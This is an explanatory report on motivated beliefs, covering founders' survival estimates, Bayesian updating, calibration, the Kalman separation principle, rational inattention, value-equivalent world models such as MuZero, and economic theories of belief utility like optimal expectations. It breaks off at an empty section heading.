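# Motivated Beliefs: When Goals Distort an Agent's Picture of the World

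## Beliefs, goals and the reasons to keep them apart

A motivated belief is an estimate that has shifted beyond what the evidence supports because of what its holder wants to be true. The holder can be a person, a company or a machine that learns from data. All of these are agents, meaning that they form estimates of how things stand and use them to choose actions that serve their goals. Standard theories of rational choice keep the estimates and the goals separate. Evidence determines the estimates, goals rank the possible outcomes, and the agent combines the two only when it chooses an action. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have all studied how this separation can fail. Such failures are hard to identify, partly because several different things look like them from outside.

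### What wanting success can do to a founder

A founder who has to estimate the chance that her new company will still be open in five years can start from public statistics. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 79.6% of US private-sector establishments born in March 2013 were still operating after one year, 50.6% after five and 34.7% after ten. *Half of new US companies disappear within 5 years* (Rim, 2025) reports a five-year figure of 51.6% for firms founded in March 2019. A fair estimate is therefore about one in two, before she considers anything particular to her own firm.

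She badly wants the company to survive, and this may affect what she checks. She phones likely customers but never looks up competitors. This is selection, in which her goals determine which facts she learns. Such gaps are common. *The entrepreneurial process*, a nationally representative survey of Americans, found that fewer than half of those who had considered starting a business took even the easiest steps, such as searching the internet for competitors or talking to a friend. This doesn't show that hope held them back, since many may have lost interest.

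The wish may also change her estimate itself, which is distortion. Given the same facts, a stranger with no stake would say 50%, but she believes 80%, and firmly enough to sign a long lease. *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988) reports a survey of 2,994 new business owners whose answers look very much like distortion. On average, they put their odds of success at 8.1 in 10, and a third of them chose 10 in 10. The question set no time limit and did not define success, so these answers can only be loosely compared with survival statistics. But the same owners gave "any business like yours" only 5.9 in 10 on average, and 68% rated their own chances above those of similar firms, while 5% rated them below. Poorly prepared owners were as confident as well-prepared ones.

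Or the founder may believe 50% and tell her investors 80%. Her estimate is then sound, and only her report of it is inflated. Collewaert's *Founders are more cautious in their financial forecasts for investors than non-founders* examines revenue forecasts that European companies sent to their venture capital investors after the first funding round. The forecasts were too high by 22% on average, by 15% for founders and by 27% for chief executives who had not founded the company. Collewaert's team interprets this as tactical, with founders taking more care to protect a long relationship. If the forecasts reflected sincere hope, founders would probably overshoot more, because the company is often their life's work. The gap between the two groups therefore fits the tactical explanation better, though it doesn't prove it.

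An investor who hears "80%" cannot tell from the number alone whether the founder believes it. The founder's private choices, such as whether she keeps her old job open, are better evidence.

### Probability, utility, Bayes' rule and calibration

A probability here is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how confident an agent is that something is true. *Thoughts and Players*, by Molnar and Loewenstein, explains that economists use "belief" to mean a subjective probability, which, unlike a taste, can in principle be checked against the facts. Utility is a number that measures how much the agent values an outcome. For each action, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products to get the action's expected utility. It then chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

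Suppose the founder would end up 80,000 dollars better off than in her old job if the company survives and 100,000 dollars worse off if it fails, and treat dollars as utility. At a 50% chance of survival, the expected value of going ahead is 40,000 minus 50,000, a loss of 10,000, so she should stay in her job. At 80%, it is 64,000 minus 20,000, a gain of 44,000, so she should go ahead. The break-even point is a little under 56%. Her utilities are the same in both calculations, so the decision changes only because her belief about the company's chances changes.

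Bayes' rule tells an agent how to revise a probability when evidence arrives. For a hypothesis $H$ and evidence $E$,

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}.$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks the procedure into two steps. The first sets the probability of every possibility that the evidence rules out to zero, and the second scales up the remaining probabilities by a common factor until they sum to one. In a hypothetical group of 200 firms like the founder's, 100 will survive and 100 will fail, and 60 of the survivors and 30 of the failures will find a paying customer within six months. If she finds one in that time, she can rule out the 110 firms that didn't. That leaves 90, of which 60 survive, so her estimate of her firm's chance of survival rises from 50% to 67%. If she finds none, she is left with the other 110, of which 40 survive, so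 her estimate falls to 36%.

Bayes' rule has no term for utility, so the founder's hopes should not affect how she updates, but they can affect her initial probabilities. One school of Bayesians accepts any initial probabilities that are consistent with one another. By that standard, a founder who starts at 95% because she likes the idea, and then updates perfectly, has broken no rule. To fault her, we need a second standard that compares her probabilities with what happens.

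A forecaster is well calibrated if about 30% of the events given a probability of 30% occur, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration can only be judged over many forecasts, because a single event either happens or doesn't. It is a modest standard. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, points out that a weather forecaster who gave the long-run frequency of rain every day would meet it without distinguishing rainy days from dry ones. Being right more often doesn't guarantee good calibration either. In an example from the Alignment Forum's *Calibration* entry, someone who is 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, while someone who is 99% confident and right 90% of the time knows more but is less well calibrated.

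Founders' forecasts of whether their ventures will survive seem to be poorly calibrated and not very informative. Hyytinen, Lahtonen and Pajarinen (2014), in *Forecasting Errors of New Venture Survival*, compared forecasts with outcomes for would-be entrepreneurs in the United States and start-ups in Finland. The forecasts were too high on average in both countries, and they barely distinguished the ventures that survived from those that closed.

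By Dawid's main theorem, a forecaster who obeys the laws of probability and gets feedback after each forecast must be certain, in advance, of being well calibrated in the long run. This holds whatever the forecaster's starting beliefs, so a wishful forecaster would be just as sure as a sober one. Introspection is therefore a poor way to catch errors from wishful thinking, and someone else has to check the forecasts against the outcomes.

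### The separation principle

The idea that an agent should work out the facts before consulting its goals has a precise version in control theory, the mathematics of steering a system that one can observe only imperfectly.

Picture a boat trying to hold a straight course. Its state $x_t$ is its position and speed relative to that course at time $t$. The helm applies a control $u_t$, wind adds a random push $w_t$, and the instruments give a reading $y_t$ blurred by noise $v_t$:

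$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t, \qquad y_t = C x_t + v_t.$$

The system is linear, meaning that effects add up in proportion to their causes, and the noise is Gaussian, meaning that it follows a bell curve. The goal is to minimize the expected total of $x_t^T Q x_t + u_t^T R u_t$. The matrix $Q$ sets the penalty for being off course, and $R$ sets the penalty for using the rudder. These penalties are called quadratic because both terms are squares.

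*Linear Quadratic Stochastic Control with Partial State Observation* (2009), a set of Stanford lecture notes, derives the best policy, which has two parts. An algorithm called the Kalman filter computes the best estimate $\hat{x}_t$ of the state from the readings so far, "ignoring the control problem". The controller then sets $u_t = K_t \hat{x}_t$, as if the estimate were the true state.

The filter predicts the boat's position, then corrects the prediction with a reading. Suppose it predicts that the boat is 10 metres right of the line, with an error variance of 4, and a reading with a variance of 1 puts the boat at 15 metres. The filter moves its estimate a fraction 4/(4 + 1) of the way towards the reading, to 14 metres. That fraction, the Kalman gain, depends on how the boat drifts and how noisy the wind and the instruments are, but not on the costs $Q$ and $R$. A captain with rocks to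 starboard and a captain trying to save fuel will steer differently, but both should believe that the boat is 14 metres right of the line. Similarly, the steering gain $K_t$ depends on the costs but not on the noise levels.

The filter does need the helm's control as an input, because the rudder moves the boat. So a captain's goals affect the estimate only through actions already taken, which enter the filter as facts like any other. In the same way, the founder can fairly raise her estimate after hiring a good salesperson. Goals also determine how much an error matters. In the Stanford notes, the lowest achievable cost is the cost with perfect knowledge of the state plus an additional term for not knowing it, and this second term does depend on $Q$ and $R$. Not knowing the boat's position matters more near rocks than in open water, although the best guess is computed the same way in both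 places.

Keeping estimates separate from goals lets an engineer use the same estimates for any goal. If the boat gets a new destination or fuel budget, the controller has to change, but the filter can stay as it is. An inspector can also check the filter without knowing where the captain wants to go. If the filter is right, its prediction errors average zero and can't be predicted from past readings. If the boat keeps turning up to the right of the filter's prediction, something in the filter's model is wrong. Similarly, the founder's bank, her landlord and a rival could all use her 50% estimate, and any of them could check it against the record.

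The full result holds only under some conditions. Georgiou and Lindquist (2011), in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux*, describe it as a decoupling of control and estimation "in certain cases", and much of their paper concerns how easily textbooks have overstated it. The principle could fail because the control and the observations depend on each other. Some ways of steering might make the observations more informative, and the quality of the estimate would then depend on the controller. In a linear system, the effect of the control is known exactly and cancels out of the estimation error, which rules this out in the usual step-by-step version of the problem. Georgiou and Lindquist show that the same conclusion in continuous time needs a proof that early authors often skipped. The principle fails in other systems, and some learning algorithms deliberately abandon it.

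Even in those cases, Bayes' rule gives a probability for every state without reference to utility, once the agent's actions and observations are fixed. The failures are limited to two conveniences of the linear case, where the controller needs only a single best guess and steering does not affect how accurate that guess will be. In this report, "separation" means the weaker property that one can compute the estimates without knowing what the agent wants.

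### Desirability bias, motivated reasoning and optimism

"Wishful thinking" is a loose term in everyday use, and people often present evidence for one kind as evidence for another. Krizan and Windschitl (2009), in *Wishful Thinking about the Future*, distinguish the kinds. Desirability bias, their stricter name for wishful thinking, means that wanting an outcome causes a person to judge it more likely. They limit it to outcomes the person does not expect to influence, so the founder is a poor test case. Wanting success makes her work harder, which makes success more likely, so some of her extra confidence may be justified. Her brother, who owns shares but has no part in running the company, would be a better test case.

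Motivated reasoning is broader and covers searching for, weighing or recalling evidence in ways that favour a wanted conclusion, which need not be about the future. For example, people who do badly on a test rate it as less valid. Krizan and Windschitl warn against assuming that what holds for such judgements also holds for forecasts, because people will find out whether a forecast was right. Some people lower their expectations as the outcome approaches, to soften a disappointment, and others avoid voicing hope for fear of jinxing the result.

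Optimism is an error in the favourable direction, whatever its cause. Krizan and Windschitl list several causes that don't involve desire, such as missing information about a risk or thinking about oneself and forgetting about the competition. Hopes can also correlate with expectations without causing them. A voter who learns that a candidate is thoughtful may like the candidate more and also, reasonably, expect a better result.

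Founders add a further complication because they chose to be founders. If a thousand people estimate the prospects of similar business ideas, with honest errors in both directions, those who err on the high side are more likely to go ahead. A survey of the people who went ahead will then find widespread optimism, even though no one's wishes affected their estimate. *Entrepreneurial optimism and survival* (Hyytinen, Lahtonen and Pajarinen, 2012) found that people in Finland with optimistic views were more likely to become entrepreneurs. Averages can mislead in other ways too. *Expectations versus Reality in Business Formation* (2026), which links 17 million US business applications to their outcomes, shows that applicants overestimated their first-year employment on average, mainly because many expected to become employers and never did. Those who expected to hire and did so usually forecast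 too few staff. The surveys of founders are therefore good evidence of optimism but weak evidence that desirability bias causes it.

### Why distortion is the deeper failure

A founder who never checks whether customers will pay keeps her forecast at 50%. Checking would have moved it to 67% or 36%, and she may well make a worse decision without that information. But 50% is the right forecast given what she knows. Across many such founders, the forecasts would be well calibrated, like those of the forecaster who always quotes the average rainfall, and the errors would fall on both sides. She can still get the information she lacks.

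A founder who reaches an estimate of 80% through wishful thinking errs in the direction of her goals, so her errors will not cancel out over many decisions. Other people also cannot use her estimate without first working out what she was hoping for, and if her goals changed, her beliefs about the facts would change too. Distortion is not always worse than ignorance, though. A slight bias may be harmless, while an agent that never checks for dangers can fail badly.

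Choosing what to learn can also distort beliefs. If the founder phones only people she expects to like the product, and treats ten yeses from them as ten answers from the general public, her estimate will rise more than the evidence justifies. She would have avoided this error by accounting for how she picked them. The next section covers the formal condition under which choosing what to learn leaves the estimate unbiased.

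Distortion can also stop an agent from looking for evidence. At 50%, the founder would stay in her job, but finding a paying customer would raise the company's expected value to 20,000 dollars. She has a 45% chance of finding one, so running that test before she decides is worth 9,000 dollars to her. If distortion raises her starting estimate to 80%, finding a customer would move it to 89% and not finding one would move it to 70%. Both are above her break-even point of 56%, so she would go ahead either way. The test is then worth nothing by her own estimate, and she has no reason to run it.

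## How payoffs decide what is tracked without biasing the estimate

The founder's customer test was worth 9,000 dollars to her because its result could change her decision. Economists' theory of rational inattention builds on this kind of calculation. It assumes that information is plentiful and attention is scarce, so an agent decides what to learn by weighing the payoff from knowing something against the attention needed to learn it. Payoffs therefore affect what the agent learns without biasing its estimates, and we can check this with a simple arithmetic rule.

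### Choosing a signal and paying for it

The theory began with the economist Christopher Sims's *Implications of rational inattention* (2003), in which an agent's actions depend on its observations only through a channel of limited capacity, like a telegraph line that carries only so many words a minute. Within that limit the agent can have any signal, and it is assumed to get the one "that would be of most value to her" (*Random Discrete Adjustment*, 2017).

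*Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) replaces the fixed limit with a price. For example, an operator decides each morning whether to run a machine or stop it for repair, and the chance of a fault is 0.2. She first chooses a signal by setting how likely each message is if there is a fault and if there isn't. She pays for the signal, receives a message, updates by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the higher expected payoff.

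The price is proportional to mutual information, the amount by which the signal reduces her uncertainty on average. Entropy measures the uncertainty. If state $k$ has probability $p_k$, then

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k, \qquad I(x;s) = H(x) - \mathbb{E}[H(x \mid s)], \qquad \text{cost} = \lambda\, I(x;s).$$

Here $x$ is the state, $s$ is the signal and $\lambda$ is the price of one unit of information. Matějka and McKay motivate the formula with an agent who learns by asking yes-or-no questions at a fixed price each. If she words them well, the average number she needs is proportional to mutual information.

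Suppose the operator picks an alarm that sounds on 75% of faulty days and 12.5% of fault-free days, which is a quarter of all days. The chance of a fault is 0.6 when the alarm sounds and 0.067 when it stays silent. With natural logarithms, her entropy starts at 0.500. It rises to 0.673 after an alarm, because she is then less sure, and falls to 0.245 after silence. Her average entropy after checking the alarm is 0.352, so the mutual information is 0.148.

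Running a faulty machine costs 2,200 dollars more than stopping it, stopping a sound one costs 850 dollars more than running it, and $\lambda$ is 1,000 dollars. Without a signal, she would run the machine every day and lose an average of 440 dollars a day. The alarm cuts that loss to 195 dollars for a fee of 148, which leaves her 97 dollars better off. Perfect knowledge would save the whole 440 dollars but cost 500. The alarm is the best signal she can buy at these prices.

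Matějka and McKay's main result describes how such an agent behaves. The probability that she takes action $i$ in state $x$ is

$$P(i \mid x) = \frac{P(i)\, e^{U(i,x)/\lambda}}{\sum_j P(j)\, e^{U(j,x)/\lambda}},$$

where $U(i,x)$ is the payoff and $P(i)$ is how often she takes action $i$ over all states. Without the weights $P(i)$, this would be the logit rule, a standard formula in which better options are chosen more often but not always. The weights tilt choices towards actions that looked good beforehand. The operator stops on 25% of days and runs on 75%, so the odds of stopping begin at 1 to 3. On a faulty day, the 2,200 dollars at stake multiply them by $e^{2.2}$, about 9, which makes them 3 to 1. On a sound day, the 850 dollars multiply them by $e^{-0.85}$, about 0.43, and she stops one time in eight. These are the alarm's own rates, because a signal that separated days on which she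 would act alike would waste money.

In *Rational Inattention*, Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021) call the effect of these weights a "bias" towards an action. Here, it is equivalent to lowering the value of stopping by about 1,100 dollars. The word can mislead, because the bias affects how often she acts, not what she believes.

### The average posterior must equal the prior

The model lets the agent choose almost any signal, but it doesn't let her choose what to conclude from it. Averaged over all the messages she might get, her updated probability (the posterior) must equal the probability she started with (the prior). Write $F$ for a fault and multiply both sides of Bayes' rule by $P(s)$. Adding up over the messages then gives

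$$\sum_s P(s)\,P(F \mid s) = \sum_s P(s \mid F)\,P(F) = P(F).$$

The last step holds because she is certain to get some message. For the alarm, $0.25 \times 0.6 + 0.75 \times 0.067 = 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.2$. If she expects her estimate to be lower tomorrow, she should lower it now.

Suppose another operator dislikes repairs and takes the same alarm to mean a 0.4 chance of a fault, but interprets silence correctly. His average estimate is $0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15$, which breaks the constraint. Over 1,000 days he hears 250 alarms and expects 100 of them to be genuine, but 150 are. At the payoffs above, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault exceeds 0.28, so he still stops after every alarm and his choices look correct. But using his 0.4 would lead to the wrong choice in a decision that depends on whether a fault is more likely than not.

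Payoffs can change nearly everything about a signal except the average of the estimates it produces. If running a faulty machine costs 5,000 dollars instead of 2,200, the best signal is a more sensitive alarm. It sounds on 34% of days and misses about one fault in 80, compared with one in four for the old alarm. The chance of a fault is now 57% after an alarm and 0.4% after silence. The operator stops the machine on about a third of days, though only a fifth have faults. Her estimates still average 0.2, which matches the fault rate, even though an outsider might think fear had distorted them.

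The rule is necessary but not sufficient. Someone who estimates 0.5 after the original alarm and 0.1 after silence also averages 0.2, though both estimates are wrong.

A low estimate after an alarm doesn't prove wishful thinking either. An operator who honestly but wrongly believes that faults occur on 10% of days, and who updates correctly, will also put the probability of a fault after an alarm at 0.4. Her other estimates distinguish her from the man who dislikes repairs. When the alarm is silent, she puts the probability at 0.03, while he puts it at 0.067. She expects alarms on 19% of days, so the weighted average of her estimates is 0.1, which matches her prior. Maćkowiak and colleagues point out that rational inattention doesn't need correct priors, though a wrong prior does extra damage because it also misdirects attention. The averaging rule therefore tests whether an agent's beliefs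 are consistent with one another, but checking their accuracy requires the record of faults.

### Wrong in a given state, calibrated overall

An inattentive agent can repeatedly make the same mistake in one state of the world. On days when the machine is faulty, the operator's estimate of the probability of a fault averages only 0.47, and on a quarter of those days she puts it at 0.067 and runs the machine. An investigator who reads only the files on breakdowns will think she was far too relaxed, because those files leave out the days when the machine is sound and her estimate is too high, averaging 0.13.

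The investigator has sorted the days by what turned out to be true, but to check calibration, we sort them by what the forecaster believed at the time. Faults occurred on 60% of the days when she said 0.6, and on about one in fifteen of the days when she said 0.067. She couldn't have improved either estimate without buying more information. Finding that people underestimated a danger in the cases where it struck is therefore weak evidence of a motivated belief, since almost any forecaster with incomplete information would look the same.

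Maćkowiak and colleagues consider an employer who must decide whether to hire an applicant of unknown quality. If good and bad applicants are equally likely beforehand, and the applicant's true worth differs from the employer's next best option by $\lambda$, the logit rule implies that the employer decides wrongly 27% of the time. When the gap is three times as large, the error rate is under 5%, because the employer puts more effort into telling good applicants from bad when a mistake would do more harm.

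In the previous section's boat example, the instruments were fixed, and the captain's goals had no effect on how far a reading moved her estimate. Her goals do have an effect if she can pay for better instruments. Maćkowiak and colleagues solve a problem of this form for a manager setting a price. Applied to the boat, with a prior variance of 4, their formula implies that a captain who would choose a reading with variance 1 near rocks would choose one with variance 16 in open water, where errors matter a quarter as much. She would then move her estimate a fifth of the way towards the reading instead of four-fifths. This smaller adjustment is the right response to a less precise instrument, though it can look like stubbornness.

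It is less clear how well people fit the full theory. In an experiment by Caplin and Dean, subjects' mistakes responded less to incentives than the mutual-information cost implies. Maćkowiak and colleagues note that this measure suits perception badly, since it makes telling 49 balls from 51 no harder than telling 10 from 90. They expect the theory to work best for repeated decisions, where people have had time to learn what is worth looking at. These problems concern how the theory measures the difficulty of getting information. The averaging rule follows from Bayes' rule alone, so it would hold under any such measure. A person breaks it by picking evidence selectively and failing to allow for that selection.

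### World models that keep only what matters for value

Engineers face a similar choice when they build reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Many of these agents learn a world model and plan with it. The traditional method trains the model to predict what the agent will observe next, regardless of the agent's goal. Like the boat's filter, such a model still works when the goal changes, a benefit that *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) stresses. But a model of limited size may use its capacity on details that don't matter to the goal.

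Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proposed training the model only on what planning needs. Let a policy $\pi$ be a rule for choosing actions, and let $v$ give a value to each state. The Bellman update

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\right]$$

adds the expected reward for acting in state $s$ to the value of the next state $S'$, discounted by a factor $\gamma$ below one. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if they produce the same update for every pair. In a navigation task, a game of catch and a pole-balancing task, Grimm and colleagues compared such models with ones trained to predict transitions as accurately as possible. The value-equivalent models led to better policies, especially when the models had to be small.

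If three-quarters of the machine's faults are electrical, the rest are hydraulic, and both kinds affect the operator's payoffs equally, a value-equivalent model can merge them into a single "fault" with a probability of 0.2 and lose nothing she needs. But the definition also allows a model that gets the probabilities wrong. Suppose a sound machine has a value of 0, a minor fault −5 and a serious fault −10. The machine is actually sound 80% of the time and has a serious fault 20% of the time, for an expected value of −2. A model in which it is sound 60% of the time, has a minor fault 40% of the time and never has a serious one also gives −2. That model is equivalent to reality for this value function, although it is badly wrong about serious faults. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes such a model as right about value "even when it is wrong on the full observation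 distribution".

Value-equivalent models give up separation, because what they should contain depends on the goal. But their ideal training target doesn't favor optimistic values, since it penalizes a value that is too high exactly as much as one that is too low. By contrast, *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that deliberately makes the model optimistic.

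The best-known system of this type is MuZero, which matched the best programs at Go, chess and shogi. One network turns an observation into a latent state, a list of numbers with no prescribed meaning. A second takes a latent state and a possible action and predicts the next latent state and the reward. A third predicts the value of a latent state and which actions are promising. Training compares the predicted rewards, values and action choices with those from real play and from MuZero's own search, but MuZero is never trained to predict the next position itself.

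### What these models lose

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) compares the models learned by dozens of MuZero agents with the real dynamics of two control tasks and the Atari game Breakout. Over a few steps, the models predicted the rewards of MuZero's own behaviour almost perfectly. The errors grew with the number of steps and were larger for action sequences that MuZero was unlikely to take. Without the learned habits that normally guide MuZero's search, planning with the learned model failed completely in two of the three tasks, while planning with the true dynamics worked. The models were accurate mainly for behaviour the agent already tended towards. The paper measures the size of the errors but not their sign, so it doesn't show whether the models tended to overestimate reward.

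One error in this family does have a direction. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) studies MuZero-style training when the world model is random. The penalty is the squared difference in value between a next state drawn from the model and one drawn from reality. Suppose again that a machine is either sound, worth 0, or faulty, worth −10, with a true fault rate of 0.2. If the model predicts a fault with probability $q$, the two draws disagree with probability $0.2 + 0.6q$, so the average penalty is $20 + 60q$. This is lowest at $q = 0$, so training would teach the model that faults never happen, which would look like wishful thinking. But if the true rate were 0.8, the same training would push $q$ to 1. Training favours the predictions that vary least, regardless of what the agent wants.

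Voelcker and colleagues remove the error by drawing several states from the model and subtracting the variance of their values, which brings the best $q$ back to 0.2. The correction clearly improved MuZero-style training on simulated humanoids and mattered less on simulated dogs. Most MuZero-style systems avoid this problem because their models are deterministic. They can predict a single latent state worth −2, which matches the average even though no real machine is ever in that state.

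A narrow goal also leaves facts out. Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, built a test in which four hidden quantities mattered for prediction and a vivid distraction filled the image. When the training target was a single value, simple readouts of the model's latent state recovered about 10% of the variation in the four quantities, against 77% when the target covered all four. Each independent prediction added to the target, from one up to four, made one more quantity recoverable. The images contained the information throughout, so its absence from the latent state reflected the training target. When Vakalis made the quantities easy to learn by reconstructing the image, a single reward was enough, because the model learned them through reconstruction.

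An agent's values for several goals can determine details of its world that its values for one goal leave open. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) starts from a maze with one goal, where the value of a square depends only on its distance from the goal. The values show whether a step brings the agent closer, but not which of two equally distant squares it leads to. Each additional goal adds an equation about the same unknown transitions, and with enough independent equations only one set of transitions fits. In a four-room grid, one goal was enough to recover the dynamics almost perfectly when moves were predictable, four when there was wind and 20 when the agent could be teleported at random. Letcher and colleagues also extracted a model from an agent trained on only four target positions for a simulated robot arm, and used it to plan for target speeds,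 which the agent had never trained on. But the extracted model is only as accurate as the agent's values, so if those values were too optimistic, the model could be too.

Even a single goal can require tracking many facts if the task is rich. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) reports on an agent trained without a separate world model in Crafter, a survival game. Changing one detail of a scene at a time showed that the agent's value estimate reflected what each achievement requires and what harms the player's health. Predicting only value can also make the value estimates worse. In the robotics system *GigaBrain-0.5M* (2026), a version that did this was the fastest but lost accuracy.

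### A missing variable and a biased one

The operator's merged model doesn't distinguish electrical faults from hydraulic ones, so she would need to learn something new if she had to order spare parts. But the model still gives the right chance of a fault. If a model put that chance at 0.1 because its owner disliked repairs, adding detail about the types of fault wouldn't correct the total.

A missing variable can produce wrong numbers too. Suppose faults occur on 40% of humid days and 10% of dry ones, and a third of days are humid. A model without humidity gives 0.2 every day, which is right over the year but too low on humid days and too high on dry ones. If the machine is moved, 0.2 becomes an underestimate on the coast and an overestimate in a desert. The direction of the error depends on where the machine goes, and an owner who hopes for few repairs gets unwelcome errors as often as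 welcome ones. If the owner's wishes had shifted the estimate, it would be too low for the climate in both places.

Records can show whether the model merely lacks humidity data or gives a biased estimate. The test is to compare its estimate with the fault rate across all the days on which it had the same information and gave that estimate, under the conditions in which it learned. If humidity is merely missing, the two will match, and recording humidity will split the days into groups with higher and lower fault rates. If the estimate is biased, the two will differ even before the days are split by humidity. An error in the direction the owner wants still doesn't prove that wanting caused it, as with the model that learned to expect no faults at all.

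## Economic models in which beliefs are valued for themselves

The operator who disliked repairs gained nothing by reading his alarm as a 0.4 chance of a fault. In a standard model of choice, a belief only guides action, so biasing it can do harm but no good. Economists who study motivated beliefs instead assume that a person can also benefit from holding a belief, apart from the decisions it guides. This benefit is called belief utility. They study how far she would distort a belief, given that she will also act on it.

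### Four reasons to hold a flattering belief

People enjoy looking forward to good things and dislike dread, and George Akerlof and William Dickens built an early model on this in 1982. As Brunnermeier and Parker (2005) summarize it in *Optimal Expectations*, workers with accurate beliefs choose an industry knowing that they will later play down its hazards to escape the fear, and may then fail to invest in safety equipment. Andrew Caplin and John Leahy's 2001 theory adds hope and anxiety to utility more generally. Their theory doesn't require self-deception, since a person with accurate beliefs can still prefer not to hear a result early.

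People also like to think well of themselves. In a 2006 model by Botond Kőszegi, a person gets utility from believing she is able, and this affects which tasks she takes on and whether she looks for more feedback. Once she has a good opinion of herself, more feedback could lower it.

Confidence can also keep a person working. *The Economics of Motivated Beliefs* (Bénabou, 2015) gives a simple version of a model Bénabou developed with Jean Tirole. Say a task takes 10 units of effort and yields a benefit of 30 if the person is talented and 15 if she isn't. When she plans the task, it is worth doing either way, but when the time comes, the effort feels like 20. If she thinks she is as likely to be talented as not, she expects a benefit of 22.5 and does the work. If she had learned that she lacked talent, she would expect 15 and give up, so she is better off not finding out.

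So far this is only selection, since her estimate of one in two is still fair. In the model, she can also receive the bad news and later remember it as good. If she doesn't allow for this habit, she becomes certain that she is talented, and her estimate is distorted. If she knows that she always does it, she learns nothing from remembering good news, and her estimate returns to one in two, which is still enough to keep her working. The motive doesn't always favour optimism. Where talent can substitute for effort, as in an exam with a fixed pass mark, a confident person may make less effort, and Bénabou notes that she would do better to underestimate herself.

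The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed another benefit, which is that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better. The founder in the first section believed 50% and told her investors 80%, so she had to keep track of two numbers and might have given herself away. If she came to believe 80%, there would be no lie to detect. Her private choices would also stop exposing her, because she would give up her old job. The drawback is that she would sign the long lease too. Bénabou cites an experiment by Gary Charness and colleagues in which people facing a contest became overconfident when confidence gave them a strategic advantage.

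These motives predict bias under different conditions. Persuasion should bias beliefs only when the person has an audience, and motivation only when the person has a task they might abandon. A belief held for motivation is also useful because it changes the person's own decisions, so it isn't belief utility in the strict sense. Anticipation can bias beliefs without an audience and about events the person can't influence, so it is the closest match to desirability bias.

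### Optimal expectations

Brunnermeier and Parker turned the anticipation motive into a general theory. In its simplest form there are two periods. The person chooses an action in the first and looks forward to the result, and in the second she gets it. Her well-being is

$$W = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\hat{\mathbb{E}}[u(a)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[u(a)],$$

where $\hat{\mathbb{E}}$ is an average using the probabilities she believes and $\mathbb{E}$ an average using the true ones. The action $a$ must be the one that looks best to her, so she can't enjoy the thought of being rich next year while saving as if she will be poor. Optimal expectations are the beliefs that make $W$ as large as possible. They must obey the laws of probability and can't make the impossible possible. Someone with a lottery ticket may believe that it will win, but someone without a ticket may not.

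Brunnermeier and Parker treat the process that selects a person's beliefs as hard-wired and unconscious. She takes the resulting probabilities at face value and updates them by Bayes' rule, so the distortion is all in her prior.

A simplified example shows the main result. Let $p$ be the true probability of an outcome she wants and $q$ her belief. Anticipation is worth $k(q-p)$ to her, and acting on the wrong belief costs $(q-p)^2$. Her net benefit is

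$$k(q-p) - (q-p)^2,$$

which is largest where its slope, $k - 2(q-p)$, is zero. The best belief is therefore $q = p + k/2$. With $p = 0.3$ and $k = 0.2$, she should believe 0.4. She gains 0.02 in anticipation and loses 0.01 through worse decisions.

The gain is first-order, growing in proportion to the bias, while the loss is second-order, growing with the square of the bias. If she had moved only from 0.3 to 0.31, the gain would have been 0.002 and the loss 0.0001, a ratio of 20 to 1. At 0.5 they are equal, and beyond that she would be better off with the accurate belief. The loss starts small because a slight change to the best available action does almost no harm, much as a step away from the top of a rounded hill hardly lowers you. Some optimism therefore always makes her better off in this example, however small $k$ is. Higher stakes reduce the best amount of optimism. If errors were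 four times as harmful, the best belief would fall to 0.325.

That argument requires actions that can change by small amounts. Many decisions are all or nothing, and for these the optimal beliefs under the theory can be far from the truth. At a true chance of 50%, the founder loses 10,000 dollars on average by going ahead. But if she is certain of success, she also enjoys the prospect of an 80,000-dollar gain until the truth comes out. Anticipation and outcome count equally in the two-period model, and together they come to 70,000, against zero for staying in her job. Once she has decided to go ahead, more confidence increases her anticipation without worsening the outcome, so certainty is optimal. By the same calculation, she should go ahead, certain of success, whenever her true chance is above 11%. Some of the owners in Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg's survey were that certain, though there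 are many other possible explanations.

In Brunnermeier and Parker's model of investment, a person either takes more risk than an unbiased investor would or bets in the opposite direction. She may also buy assets that lose money on average if, like lottery tickets, they offer a small chance of a very large gain. In one example, the true probability of the good state is 0.75. At the equilibrium price, 78% of investors put that probability at 0.82 and hold the risky asset, while the other 22% put it at 0.38 and bet against the asset. Both groups overestimate the probability of the outcome that would pay them, so a gloomy forecast can be as wishful as a cheerful one, depending on what the forecaster has at stake.

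The theory explains saving less well. It implies that people overestimate their future income, feel certain of it and save too little. Each year, their income is on average lower than they expected, and they blame bad luck. Yet Bénabou cites survey research by Puri and Robinson in which more optimistic people worked more and saved more. This finding is a better fit for the idea that confidence motivates people than for the idea that they spend early because they expect to be rich.

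Brunnermeier and Parker also argue that people with optimal expectations need not lose out to people with unbiased beliefs. They say that optimal expectations respond to how harmful mistakes would be, which makes the people who hold them harder to exploit than people with a fixed bias. They add that some environments reward risk-taking, and that happiness is linked to better health. These arguments show that such beliefs could survive competition, but not that anyone holds them.

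### Charging for distance from the evidence

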